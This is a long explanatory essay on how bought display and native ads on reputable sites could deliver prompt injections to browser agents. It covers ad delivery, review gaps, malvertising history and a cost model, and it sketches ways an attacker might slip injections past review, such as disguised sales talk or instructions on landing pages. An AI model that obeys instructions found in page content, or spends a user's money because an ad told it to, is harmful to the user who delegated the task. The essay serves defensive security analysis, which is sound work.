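# Paid ads and sponsored search results as a way to deliver prompt injections to AI agents

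## How a paid ad could carry an instruction to an AI agent

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for its user by reading web pages, clicking, typing and moving from page to page. Some agents are built into a browser, as with Perplexity's Comet or Google's Gemini in Chrome, and others are separate programs that control an ordinary browser. The best-known attack on them is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text or an image in what the model reads, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

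Attackers can put such text on their own site or in a comment on someone else's, and they could also buy ad space for it. Publishers often sell space on their pages through an ad network, a company that sells many publishers' ad space to advertisers, and almost anyone can open an advertiser's account. An agent gathering the day's news from a newspaper's site may therefore read a stranger's ad along with the articles. *Mind the Web* (2025), a paper on the security of web agents, lists ads, user comments and forum posts among the content that agents pass to their models.

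### What a web agent takes in

A language model receives a web page only through the code around it, called the harness. The harness converts the page into text or an image, sends that to the model with the user's request, and carries out whatever action the model specifies. It then captures the page again and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by how the model receives a page. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, uses the page's HTML and the tree of elements that the browser builds from it. Microsoft's WebSurfer uses the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page that browsers build for screen readers. Many agents mix these forms. An agent that works from text usually gets a numbered list of elements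 and picks one by its number, such as clicking element 1582, while an agent that works from a screenshot must give a screen position.

The form in which an agent receives a page affects which ads can reach the model. A screenshot captures the words in an image banner, but only once the agent has scrolled to it. Text taken from the markup can include material far down the page or hidden from people, but it can miss a banner whose message exists only as pixels. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) encountered this difference in *Machine-Readable Ads*, where they asked agents built on Browser Use, with three models of that year, to subscribe to a clone of an Austrian news site. The side banners led to the subscription page, but when they were plain images inside a link, no agent clicked them in ten runs per model. When the researchers laid a real button element over the banners, every run that used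 a banner chose the left-hand one. Because the researchers counted clicks, some of the banners may have reached the model and been ignored. Operator, which works from pixels, did not click the side banners either.

### Why a model can mistake page content for an order

In guidance for developers of browser agents, Google (2026) attributes the weakness to how models take input. Instructions and data arrive as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, which includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the web page.

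Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the older attack it is named after. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, though not all of them do, and SQL injection still ranks among the most dangerous software weaknesses. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers train models to rank the user's request above text from third parties. This helps, but the models learn only a tendency, which can fail on a particular input.

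Converting a page to text makes an ad harder to tell apart from the rest of the page. A person looking at a newspaper's site sees a border around the ad, a small label and a change of typeface, and has learned to ignore ads marked this way. Once a harness has turned the page into text, an ad and the site's own checkout button are "both just text" (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*). The text in an ad cannot send a request or submit a form, but the agent can do both, often while logged in to the user's accounts, so the text only has to persuade the agent. Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority that the attacker lacks and the attacker gets it to use that authority on his behalf.

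### The path of one display ad

Suppose a shop wants to advertise hiking boots on a newspaper's site with a display ad, which is a text, image or HTML ad in a slot on the page. The shop opens an account with an ad network and uploads a creative, which consists of the ad's text, images, markup and link. At this stage, the shop has written all of the ad's text. Clicking the link opens a landing page, which the shop usually controls too.

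An ad's format limits how much an advertiser can write. A static ad holds a headline, a sentence or two, a button label, an image and a link. An HTML ad is a small web page with its own scripts and style sheets. It can contain text that the browser never displays, and its scripts can change the ad after it loads.

According to Google's *About restricted ad formats and features*, an account is eligible for HTML5 ads only if it is more than 90 days old, has spent more than $9,000 and has a good record of following policy, though the same page also lists a spend of $1,000 among the criteria for approving an application. Other accounts can use AMPHTML, a restricted form of HTML, or responsive ads, for which Google arranges the advertiser's text and images itself. An attacker with a new account would most likely be limited to text, pictures and a link. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025)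 set the same limits for the ad buyer in its laboratory attack.

The network then puts the ad through ad review, the automatic and human checks on the creative, the advertiser and the landing page. If the ad passes, it can be shown to readers. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (Tang and Yu, 2022) describes how an ad is chosen. When a reader opens the newspaper's page, the page requests an ad. An exchange, which sells each slot by automatic auction, passes the page's address and some information about the reader to bidding services that act for advertisers. Each service returns a price. The exchange picks a winner, charges it and tells the publisher to show the winning ad. This usually takes less than 100 milliseconds, so nobody at the newspaper has time to look at the boots ad before the reader sees it.

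The reviewer may not have seen that exact ad either. Microsoft's *Banner ad markup bidding* documents a test feature of Xandr, the company's ad exchange, in which a bidder registers one sample creative per brand or campaign. Once the sample passes the audit, the bidder can send other banners for the same brand as HTML inside each bid. Xandr scans these periodically and can reject a bidder's creative if its content departs from the sample. The bidder can therefore change the wording up to the moment of display, although the exchange decides who may bid and approves the sample.

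The ad finally loads in the reader's browser, commonly inside an iframe, which is a page embedded in another page. The publisher sets the frame's size and position, and the advertiser's side fills it. Browsers separate the two by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port that content comes from. Under the same-origin policy, a frame from one origin cannot read or change a page from another (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). A hostile script in the boots ad therefore cannot rewrite the newspaper's article or copy what the reader has typed into the comment box.

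Publishers can weaken this protection. Google's *Understanding SafeFrame and managing your settings* describes the container that Google's publisher software puts around many ads by default, a frame with its own origin and extra restrictions. Publishers may switch it off for chosen bidders to sell larger and more interactive formats or to measure ads better. An automatic setting, also on by default, switches it off where a meaningful share of the publisher's other ads already run without it. An ad outside the container shares the page's origin, and Google warns that a malicious ad could then alter the page.

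An agent can also undo the separation without any change by the publisher. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that some agentic browsers pass the content of frames to the model and others leave it out. Where the model receives the article and the ad together, an advertiser can use the ad's text to instruct the agent to do things the ad's own code could not, such as reading the page around the frame and sending the contents elsewhere. The separation then depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

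### Why a reputable site matters

An attacker who buys ads doesn't have to get agents to visit a site of their own, because users already send their agents to newspapers, shops and travel sites that show ads. A user who trusts a newspaper trusts its journalists and perhaps its technical staff, but not whoever won the last ad auction, and the newspaper itself may not know who that was. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of web pages. They also found that about half of websites display content they did not load themselves, because one third party had brought in another.

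An allow-list, a list of domains that an agent may visit, has the same gap. A cautious company might let its agent open only a few dozen well-known sites. If the harness checks only the address of the page, the boots ad loads along with the newspaper. A stricter harness would also check the origin of each frame. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a design, in which frames unrelated to the task, including banner ads, never reach the model, although Google began with a simpler version. Parker also lists content delivered through ads as a priority in Google's testing of its agent.

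Checks on frames miss content that a third party's script writes directly into the publisher's page, because the browser attributes that content to the publisher. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. That figure includes widgets, feeds and other material as well as ads, so it doesn't measure how many ads would be missed, but it suggests that an origin check alone would miss a good deal of third-party content.

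An allow-list still helps against one kind of attack. If the ad is meant to draw a click, its landing page will normally be on a domain outside the list, and the harness can refuse to open it. The allow-list would not stop an ad that asks the agent to act on the newspaper's own site or another listed site. A reputable publisher may also be more selective about whose ads it accepts, which lowers the attacker's chances of placing one.

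### Five steps from purchase to harm

For a bought ad to hurt somebody through an agent, five things have to happen in order:

1. The ad network accepts the ad.
2. The network serves the ad to an agent's session.
3. The ad's content enters the model's input.
4. The agent acts on it, for example by clicking.
5. The action does harm, such as a payment, a leak of private data or a malicious download.

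The chance that a given attempt goes all the way is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(accepted) × P(served to an agent | accepted) × P(in the model's input | served to an agent) × P(agent acts | in the input) × P(harm | agent acts)

The bar means "given that", and each condition also assumes the earlier steps happened. Researchers who write an ad into a test page and count clicks have set the first two factors to 1, and often the third. They report an engagement rate, the share of trials in which the agent clicks the planted button or link, whatever happens next. Others report an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet their own criterion for success, which may be a click or a completed theft.

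It is also easy to count a step twice. If half of all agents receive ad frames and click the planted ad 2% of the time, and the other half never receive them, a test across all agents would give a click rate of 1%. Multiplying that 1% by one-half to account for the agents that can't see the ad gives 0.5%, which is wrong because the 1% already includes them. Another mistake is to apply an old model's click rate to the agents people use today.

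The fifth factor depends on what the agent can reach. Rijo recounts a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An ad supplies only the untrusted content, and the user supplies the rest by logging the agent in and letting it act. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to a fake Walmart store to buy a watch, and in some runs the agent entered the saved address and card details and paid without asking for confirmation. Browser makers try to interrupt this step. According to Parker, Chrome's agent tries to stop and ask before it completes a purchase or sends a message.

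### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the ad network has accepted the ad and shows it 1,000,000 times, and 0.1% of those impressions, or 1,000, go to agents. Half of these agents pass the ad to the model, which leaves 500 cases. The agent clicks in 2% of those cases, or 10 times, and 10% of the clicks end in harm, so the expected number of harms is one.

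Advertisers often pay per thousand impressions, a price known as CPM. At an assumed CPM of $2, the campaign costs $2,000. That is $2 for each agent that loads the ad, $4 for each time the ad enters a model's input, $200 for each agent click and $2,000 for each harm.

Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, so the same percentage change in any factor has the same effect. The factors differ in how far they could still rise. The table shows the result of raising each factor to 100% while keeping the others unchanged.

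| Factor | Invented value | Expected harms if this factor alone were 100% | Cost per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression goes to an agent | 0.1% | 1,000 | $2 |
| Ad enters the model's input | 50% | 2 | $1,000 |
| Agent clicks | 2% | 50 | $40 |
| Click ends in harm | 10% | 10 | $200 |

The share of impressions that go to agents has by far the most room to grow. In this example, the attacker spends 99.9% of the money on showing boot ads to people. If agents grew to 1% of the audience, the same $2,000 would be expected to cause ten harms, at $200 each, without any improvement in the attack.

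The true share is hard to determine. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the security company HUMAN showing that traffic from agents that act on pages grew 7,851% in a year, but it remained a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research. Agents also don't get an ad on every visit. Azad and Waters (2026) write in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* that HUMAN's systems detect tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week and filter all of them as invalid traffic, which should keep many buyers' ads away from agents that identify themselves. Still, an executive at DoubleVerify, which measures ads, told MediaPost that agents shopping for their users take in ads in a few scenarios.

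An expected harm of one per campaign is an average, and the harms would probably be concentrated in a few campaigns. The same few models read the same ad repeatedly, so an ad that works once is likely to work again. For example, nine campaigns might cause no harm and a tenth might cause ten harms.

The example also leaves out the cost of getting the ad through review. If the network accepts one attempt in five, and each attempt costs the attacker $50 in accounts and preparation, the attacker needs five attempts on average, which adds $250 to the $2,000. Even fairly strict review would therefore raise the cost of a harm by only about an eighth. To raise it substantially, the network would have to reject nearly every malicious ad, or each rejection would have to cost the attacker much more than a lost account.

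The third factor, the share of agents that take in the ads, gives the browser maker a better way to reduce harm, although it has the least room to grow of the factors in the table. If browsers withheld ads from the model reliably enough to cut that share from half to 1%, the expected number of harms would fall to 0.02 and the cost of each would rise to $100,000.

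## Case reports and measurements of malicious ads on reputable sites

Criminals have long been getting hostile ads accepted, the first of those five steps. Malvertising, the use of bought ads to spread malware, scams or phishing, was already more than ten years old when Virus Bulletin (2014), a trade publication on malware, reported a surge in it. Its examples included ads that attackers bought through Google's DoubleClick ad exchange and the Zedo ad network to infect readers of Israeli newspapers. Such campaigns show how strangers have placed hostile ads on trusted pages, but they targeted people, so they can't show what an agent would do with a hostile ad.

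### Four campaigns, 2009 to 2026

In September 2009 someone posing as Vonage, an internet telephone company, bought ads on the New York Times website directly from the paper. Vonage had advertised there before, and the paper thought the order came straight from the company, so it let the buyer deliver the ads through an outside vendor it had not vetted. This account comes from the paper's own reporter, quoted in Daring Fireball's *NYTimes.com Delivered Malware Through Rogue Ad Server* (2009). For a week the ads looked like ordinary product ads, according to the Times company's statement in The New York Times' *Times Site Was Victim of a Malicious Ad Swap*. Then, over a weekend, the buyer swapped them for fake virus warnings.

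Readers did not have to click the ad to see the warning. Troy Davis, a blogger who also ran a web services company, saw it on the Saturday night. He found that JavaScript in a Times ad had sent his browser to another site, where a window imitated a virus scan and displayed a false infection warning. TahawulTech reported his finding, along with a notice in which the Times blamed "an unauthorized advertisement". The Times had accepted the advertiser, but its staff had never seen the version of the ad that ran that weekend. A spokeswoman said afterwards that the Times would no longer let advertisers use unfamiliar outside vendors.

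Around the new year of 2014, Yahoo's own ad server delivered malicious ads. Fox-IT (2014), a Dutch security company that monitors its clients' networks for intrusions, traced a batch of infections on 3 January to visits to yahoo.com. Some of the ads were frames loaded from the attackers' domains, two of which were two days old. These frames sent the browser, again without a click, to an exploit kit, a program that tries known security holes, in this case in Java, and installs malware when one works.

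From a sample of traffic, Fox-IT estimated that the malicious site received 300,000 visits an hour. It estimated about 27,000 infections an hour by applying 9%, a typical infection rate for such kits, rather than by counting infections. Yahoo said the ads ran on its European sites from 31 December until it removed them on 3 January, according to a statement that a reader quoted below SANS Internet Storm Center's *Malicious Ads from Yahoo*. The group had probably started earlier, since Cisco's *Malicious Ads from Yahoo Just the Tip of the Iceberg* describes older servers that the group appears to have used for the same purpose from late November. Fox-IT could not identify the group. A US Senate subcommittee later investigated malvertising, with testimony from Yahoo and Google. It concluded that people could pick up malware without doing anything "other than visiting a mainstream website",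 as CIO's *Online advertising poses significant security, privacy risks to users* reports.

In March 2016 attackers ran malicious ads on MSN, the New York Times, AOL, Newsweek and several other large sites at the same time. The BBC, whose own site was affected, reported that the ads had come through four ad networks, which SecurityWeek names as Google, AppNexus, AOL and Rubicon. According to Bonderud (2016), the ad automatically sent the browser to two malware servers, one of which delivered the Angler exploit kit. The attack infected some visitors' computers with ransomware. Several security companies independently noticed the campaign because Angler's activity jumped that weekend. Proofpoint's *Video Malvertising Bringing New Risks to High-Profile Sites* describes a large campaign that began to appear on 13 March and used both video and banner ads on sites including MSN, Fox News and the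 Guardian.

The attackers in 2016 seem to have relied on the reputation of a domain they took over. Researchers at the security company Trustwave found that the domain had once supplied legitimate ads and that the attackers acquired it after its owner failed to renew it in January. According to Security Affairs, this history helped the attackers pass some checks because traffic from the domain looked legitimate.

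The newest of the four campaigns builds its malware inside the visitor's browser. In July 2026 the ad-security company Confiant described the operation, which had been running display ads since late 2024 in 12 countries, including Japan, Brazil and Great Britain. The ads in Confiant's *SourTrade* imitate TradingView, a charting service; Solana, a cryptocurrency; and Luno, a cryptocurrency exchange. A click leads to a copy of the brand's site that offers a download. The page's script then assembles the malware from parts that look harmless individually, so no finished malicious file crosses the network for a scanner to catch. The result is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other private data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SourTrade Malvertising Campaign Secretly Builds Malware in the Browser*.

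Confiant names neither the publishers that carried the ads nor the companies that sold the slots. It found tracking code for the ad systems of Google, Meta and X on the landing pages and concluded that the operators may use all three. SourTrade is therefore weak evidence about reputable sites in particular, though it is good evidence that a malicious display campaign can still last well over a year. In the 2009, 2014 and 2016 cases, the ad itself sent the reader to the hostile site, whereas a SourTrade ad only has to get the reader to click on a false claim.

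### How common malicious ads are

Two large academic studies measured how often this happens. In the first, *Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), a program visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from June to September 2011, loading each page three times per visit to draw different ads. It followed every automatic redirect but clicked on nothing. Of the 90,000 pages, 53,100 produced ad traffic.

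Google's and Microsoft's malware scanners flagged 286 of the pages. The researchers used these cases to train their own detector, which examines the chain of servers that delivers an ad rather than what the ad displays. It considers features such as how long each domain's registration lasts, whether the domain belongs to a known ad company and how often two neighbours in the chain appear together. The detector flagged 617 pages, including some from a further crawl in October, and about a tenth of the 617 were false alarms. Li and colleagues conclude that more than 1% of the pages with ads led to malvertising. That count includes click fraud, in which a site secretly sends its visitors' browsers to an advertiser's page to collect the fee, so not all of the malvertising endangered readers.

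Much of the malicious advertising came through resale, in which an ad network that has bought a slot from a publisher sells it to another network, which may sell it again. DoubleClick appeared in 101 of the malicious delivery chains that the two scanners found. It connected directly to a malicious server in only 8 of them, and the other 93 passed through more than one ad network. In one campaign, the attackers set up their own ad network with a name close to that of a legitimate company, and DoubleClick passed visitors on to it. The fake network displayed a normal picture and added a hidden frame that led to a fake virus scanner. The campaign reached 65 publishers' pages in two months. Its operators showed the malicious content only to selected visitors and rotated through more than 24 ad networks, none of which Google's scanner had blocked.

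*The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) tested 673,596 distinct ads collected over three months, using a simulated browser that checks for attacks, 49 blacklists of bad domains, and VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus products. The tests flagged 6,601 ads, about 1%. Nearly three-quarters of these came from a domain on more than five blacklists, so in most cases the researchers inferred the danger from the server's reputation rather than observing an attack. Some of the pages they visited came from an antivirus company's list of sites with a bad history, which probably raised the rate.

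Zarras and colleagues compared ads on popular and obscure sites, and the result is relevant to anyone who would limit an agent to well-known sites. The 10,000 most popular sites showed 76.6% of all the ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones, while the 10,000 least popular in the ranking showed 11.6% and 6.2%. An ad on a top site was therefore about twice as likely to be malicious as an ad on a bottom site. The researchers think the attackers wanted as many infections as possible and did not care which site delivered them.

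Both studies are more than a decade old, and browsers have since dropped the plug-ins that many of these attacks exploited. The newest large-scale figure comes from the security company Confiant. PropellerAds' *How to Protect Ad Campaigns from Malware Traffic in 2026* reports Confiant's finding that about one in every 78 ads people saw on tens of thousands of mainstream sites in the first half of 2025 carried a scam, malware or AI-generated deception. Confiant sells protection against bad ads and PropellerAds runs an ad network, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

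Confiant's rate of one in 78, or 1.3%, is close to the academic results, but the similarity isn't evidence of a steady rate over fifteen years, because Li and colleagues counted home pages, Zarras and colleagues counted distinct ads, and Confiant counted ad impressions. Confiant's definition also includes many scams with no malware. Different scanners may give different answers too. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (Nettersheim, Arlt and Rademacher, 2024) calls it an open question how far services such as VirusTotal take malicious ads into account, and whether their results are consistent.

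### Ads that look like articles

Most of the ads that Zarras and colleagues collected arrived in iframes, but native ads, which are paid items styled like the publisher's own content, may not. On a news site, a native ad often appears as another headline and picture in the list of stories. An ad network's script can write it straight into the publisher's page, where it takes on the site's fonts and layout. The design Parker describes for Chrome, which keeps banner frames from reaching the model, would not remove an ad inserted this way because it has no frame of its own.

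A paid article on a publisher's own site can fill the whole page with the advertiser's words. In 2013, for example, The Atlantic ran a sponsored story praising the leader of the Church of Scientology in the same format as its regular articles. An agent reading that page would take in hundreds of words of advertiser text from the publisher's own origin. An attacker would probably find this route harder, since the publisher's staff are more likely to deal with the buyer and read the text themselves.

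The example comes from *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which studies a related and much more common arrangement. The reader of a news site clicks an ad, often a native one, and lands on an outside page that looks like journalism but sells a product. The researchers call this page an advertorial. They visited 450 news sites from two locations in the EU and one in the United States, five times each between October 2024 and February 2025. On each visit they opened the home page and five other pages and collected every ad, which gave them 186,124 distinct ad links in all.

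They sorted the links with two tests and classed a landing page as problematic only if it failed both. One test checked for the usual parts of an advertorial, such as legal disclaimers, reader comments and testimonials. The other used security services and similar sources to estimate whether the domain was suspicious. The combined method raised no false alarms on 731 pages that the researchers also judged by hand, but it missed about 40% of the problematic advertorials, so its totals are probably too low.

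Even so, it found more than 10,000 ads that led to problematic advertorials. From each location, 35% to 37% of the news sites showed at least one, including the Guardian, Euronews and CNN. Taboola and Outbrain, two companies that specialise in native ads, delivered about 64% and 31% of them. Google and Microsoft also delivered some. The researchers checked 100 ads from these large networks by hand, and all were problematic. One domain's ads appeared on 116 of the sites. About 44% of the advertorials sold health products, often with invented authors, and some domains showed an unrelated or empty home page to anyone who did not arrive through the ad.

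The study examined labelling on the landing pages but not on the news sites, where the researchers assume that the networks usually mark the ads as sponsored. The advertorials typically carried a short label such as "Advertorial" at the very top. The fuller disclaimer, identifying the page as an ad and not news, appeared at a median of 96% of the way down. In 42% of cases, its contrast with the background fell below the web's accessibility minimum. The placement and low contrast make the disclaimer easy for people to miss, but an agent that receives the whole page as text would get it as clearly as the headline.

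Of the evidence on ads aimed at people, the evidence on deceptive ads is closest to prompt injection, because much of the harm comes from what the text claims. Large networks accepted thousands of ads for pages that deceive readers, and prominent newspapers showed them. But a false claim about a weight-loss pill is not an instruction to a machine, and a network that accepts such claims might reject ads containing prompt injections.

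### What carries over to ads written for agents

The cases leave little doubt that an attacker can buy or hijack ad space on a trusted site. They don't show how likely any one attempt is to succeed, because researchers who crawl the web see only the ads that got through. If 10% of submitted ads were malicious and review stopped 90% of the malicious ones, about 1% of the ads that ran would be malicious. The same would be true if 1% of submissions were malicious and review stopped none of them. The measured rates near 1% are therefore consistent with either strict or ineffective review.

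Even when a malicious ad was on the page, an agent may not have received the hostile part. SourTrade's operators, like those of the fake ad network in 2011, try to show it only to promising human victims and hide it from anything that looks automated, so an agent might have received a blank page. An attacker targeting agents would have to select for them instead, or pay to reach everybody.

The older attacks also needed things that an injection does not. The New York Times attacker needed a famous client's identity and permission to serve ads from an outside vendor. The attackers in 2016 needed a domain with a respectable history and a working exploit. Words in an ordinary text ad or banner image need none of this, so an advertiser with a new account and no permission to run code could at least try an injection. The defences that publishers adopted against code don't apply either. In SC Media's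 *New York Times inadvertently sold ad space to hackers*, Davis advised publishers to consider accepting only banner images and text ads, and no frames from an advertiser's address. That would have stopped the fake virus scan, but banner images and text ads can still carry an injection.

The detectors in the two academic studies respond to strange redirects, disreputable domains and malicious files. A static ad with a prompt injection in its text may have none of these, so such scanners could easily miss it. The measured rates of malicious ads therefore don't show how many ads carry injections, if any do.

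A reviewer who reads the ad can catch a plain-text injection more easily than the attacks of 2009 or 2016. In 2009, the Times approved a harmless ad and its readers got a different one. If the ad is a fixed text or picture, anything meant for the agent has to be there when the reviewer looks, and a boots ad that addresses an AI assistant should stand out to a person or to a language model that checks ads. An attacker has two obvious ways to avoid this. He can phrase the injection as ordinary sales talk, which gives the reviewer less reason to object but also gives the agent less reason to do anything unusual. Or he can put the instructions on the landing page, as SourTrade does with its malware, so that the ad only has to get the agent to click.

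An injected ad is less effective for the attacker than an exploit kit. An exploit kit can infect a computer with the right vulnerability without anyone's consent. An injection has to persuade a model trained to resist it, and can do only what the agent's permissions allow. Fox-IT estimated that the Yahoo attack drew 300,000 visits and caused 27,000 infections an hour. At the invented rates in the earlier worked example, injections shown to the same traffic would cause harm about once every three hours.

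That harm would also be harder to notice. Davis found the Times ad because a false alarm filled his screen. Fox-IT found the Yahoo ads in its clients' network traffic, and Malwarebytes, another security company, spotted the 2016 campaign from a spike in malicious activity. An agent tricked by an ad into buying the wrong item or sending an email produces traffic that looks like its normal work, and the user may not be watching. Even once someone notices, there is no security hole for a software company to close. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a lack of well-known exploit kit cases would be.

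## What ad review checks and what gets through

Before an injected ad can cause harm, it has to pass the network's ad review. Laboratory tests of injected ads skip this step, so estimates of the chance of acceptance have to rely on how networks treat other deceptive ads. Most of the evidence concerns Google, which publishes its rules, yearly totals and a searchable archive of the ads it has run.

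### How a large network reviews an ad

Google's checks start when an advertiser sets up an account, as its systems look for signs of fraud such as illegitimate payment information. Google also asks advertisers to verify their identity. Under its *Ads transparency* policy, people can look up who an advertiser is, where it is located and which ads it runs. Google says improvements to its language models in 2024 helped it block billions of ads that broke its rules before they reached a consumer.

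In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. The share of verified accounts may be much lower, because a few large companies can place many of the ads people see. Verification would have been a good defence against the buyer who posed as Vonage in 2009, but it does less against someone who advertises through their own real company or has taken over an honest advertiser's account.

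Automatic systems then check the ad's content and landing page against the network's policies, and people review some cases. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most responsive search ads, a text format, as soon as advertisers submitted them. It planned to extend this to other formats during 2026, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site.

People can check only a small share of ads. Google has thousands of staff who write and enforce its ad policies, according to Newsday. If 5,000 of them each checked 200 ads a day for 250 days, they would review 250 million ads. That is about 3% of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, and that total excludes the ads it approved. Software must therefore decide nearly every case, and Google increasingly uses its Gemini models to do this.

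An ad that passes review may still face limits on where or to whom it can run. Google restricted 4.8 billion ads this way in 2025. Google can also withdraw approval later, after rechecking a running ad or receiving a complaint. With help from Gemini, it acted on four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024.

Experts interviewed for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, described other platforms that similarly combine an advertiser's behaviour, account details and payment information with automatic detection, human review and user reports. They also said that platforms can be lenient with people who break the rules, and suggested that stronger penalties may be needed. Leniency would help someone trying to place an injection, because they could reword a rejected ad and submit it again without penalty.

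The landing page is harder to check than the ad, because the advertiser can change it after approval. Some advertisers also use cloaking, which shows reviewers a harmless page and chosen visitors a different one. Google's policies forbid cloaking, but the company's *A new way we're helping others track frauds and scams online* describes scammers who use it to send people to pages with false virus warnings. A later Google warning, *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, lists cloaked malvertising among the tactics scammers use to promote fake AI apps. Checking the page again after approval helps only if the reviewer gets the same page as the visitors.

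Publishers can also use Google's publisher tools to block particular advertisers, whole categories of ads and individual ads. Some pay a security company such as Confiant to scan ads as they load. But staff at a newspaper that shows thousands of different ads a day can't read them all, and scanners built to find malware can miss an injection that contains only text.

### Which rules an injected instruction would break

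Some existing rules would cover the cruder kinds of injection. Google's misrepresentation policy forbids ads that imitate system warnings, site warnings or dialog boxes, and ads that picture features that don't work, such as a close button. Google wrote these rules to stop ads from tricking people into clicking, but they would apply equally to a banner telling an agent that it must press a button before it can read the article. The laboratory attack *AdInject* used ad text meant to mislead agents into clicking, so a real advertiser who tried it could violate the same policy. If the harm comes after the click, Google's bans on malicious software, cloaking and evading its review may also apply.

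An ad that addresses the agent openly and claims nothing false is harder to classify under these rules. Suppose the boots ad asks any AI assistant reading it to put a pair in the user's basket. It doesn't imitate a warning or hide who is selling the boots, and the boots may be good. A reviewer who assumes the reader is a person would probably see an odd sales pitch. But an agent that obeyed would have spent its user's money because a stranger told it to.

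Google's report on 2025 sorts the ads it blocked or removed into sixteen categories, from trademark infringement to counterfeit goods, and none of them is prompt injection or text aimed at AI. In May 2026, *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate generative AI answers. Those policies apply to web pages in search results, not ads. No ad network is known to have a published rule or review tool that names prompt injection. Such rules or tools may still exist, because networks don't publish everything they tell their reviewers and the many smaller networks have their own rules.

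A network that wanted such a rule would also have to decide what to forbid. It could hardly ban all text written for machines, because honest advertisers have good reason to give shopping agents a price, size and delivery date in a form they can easily read. The rule would have to separate product information from instructions to the agent, and advertising is full of mild instructions such as "Buy now". A narrower ban might cover ads that falsely claim authority, for example by posing as the user, the website or the agent's developer, and ads that ask an agent for anything unrelated to the product.

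A specific rule doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Google announced in 2018 that it would restrict ads for outside tech-support services worldwide because scammers were abusing them. In August and September 2026, Google ads still led people from at least 284 legitimate websites, none of which had been broken into, to a false security lock and a scam support number, according to Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026), which used data from the security company Netskope.

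### Why the number of blocked ads does not give a miss rate

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up 63% from 5.1 billion the year before. The largest category was abuse of the ad network (1.29 billion), followed by violations of the rules on personalised ads (755 million), violations of legal requirements (647 million) and misrepresentation (422 million). About 602 million of the ads, or 7%, broke the policies that Google associates most closely with scams.

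Over the same period, the number of suspended advertiser accounts fell by 36%, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. Google says it can now act more precisely because Gemini is better at identifying an ad's intent, and it reports that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%. That explanation may well be right, but the totals alone don't show whether Google got better at catching bad ads, scammers submitted more of them, or a few advertisers uploaded the same ad thousands of times.

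Google also reports that it stopped more than 99% of these ads before anyone saw them. Three quantities explain what this percentage means. Let B be the number of bad ads that Google blocked before display, R the number it removed after people had seen them, and U the number that broke the rules without Google ever catching them. Google's percentage is

B / (B + R)

whereas the miss rate, the share of all bad ads that got through to readers, is

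(R + U) / (B + R + U)

Google can't count U because it failed to recognise those ads. The table uses 8.3 billion for B + R and exactly 99% for Google's percentage, which makes R 83 million, and shows results for three invented values of U.

| Bad ads that Google never caught (U) | Google's percentage | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 500 million | 99% | 6.6% |
| 4 billion | 99% | 33.2% |

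In one line of its report, Google states that it blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. A fuller statement elsewhere in the report limits this claim to the ads that Google blocked or removed, so the percentage is consistent with both very good and poor review.

Even a true miss rate for all bad ads would not apply to prompt injections, because most categories of bad ads don't involve deceiving a reader, let alone an AI model. A review system could be excellent at spotting trademarks and nearly useless at spotting instructions to an agent, or the reverse. To measure the miss rate for injections, someone would have to submit a known number of them, with an ad network's permission, and count how many it approved.

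### Deceptive software ads that passed Google's review

Outsiders can see only the ads Google approves. A 2026 paper by researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands, *AdLens: Efficient Detection of Deceptive Software Ads*, examined approved ads for software, mobile apps and electronics. NYU Tandon announced the result under the title *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds*.

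The researchers took 188,834 ads from the Ads Transparency Center, Google's public archive. Each had run in at least one country of the European Economic Area. Removing exact duplicates of the ad text left 112,761. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method that used only AI models, nearly all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A small Google model, EmbeddingGemma, ranked the ads by how closely they resembled known scam patterns. Two larger models, Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 3, then classified the suspicious ads independently, and Gemma 4, also made by Google, settled their disagreements.

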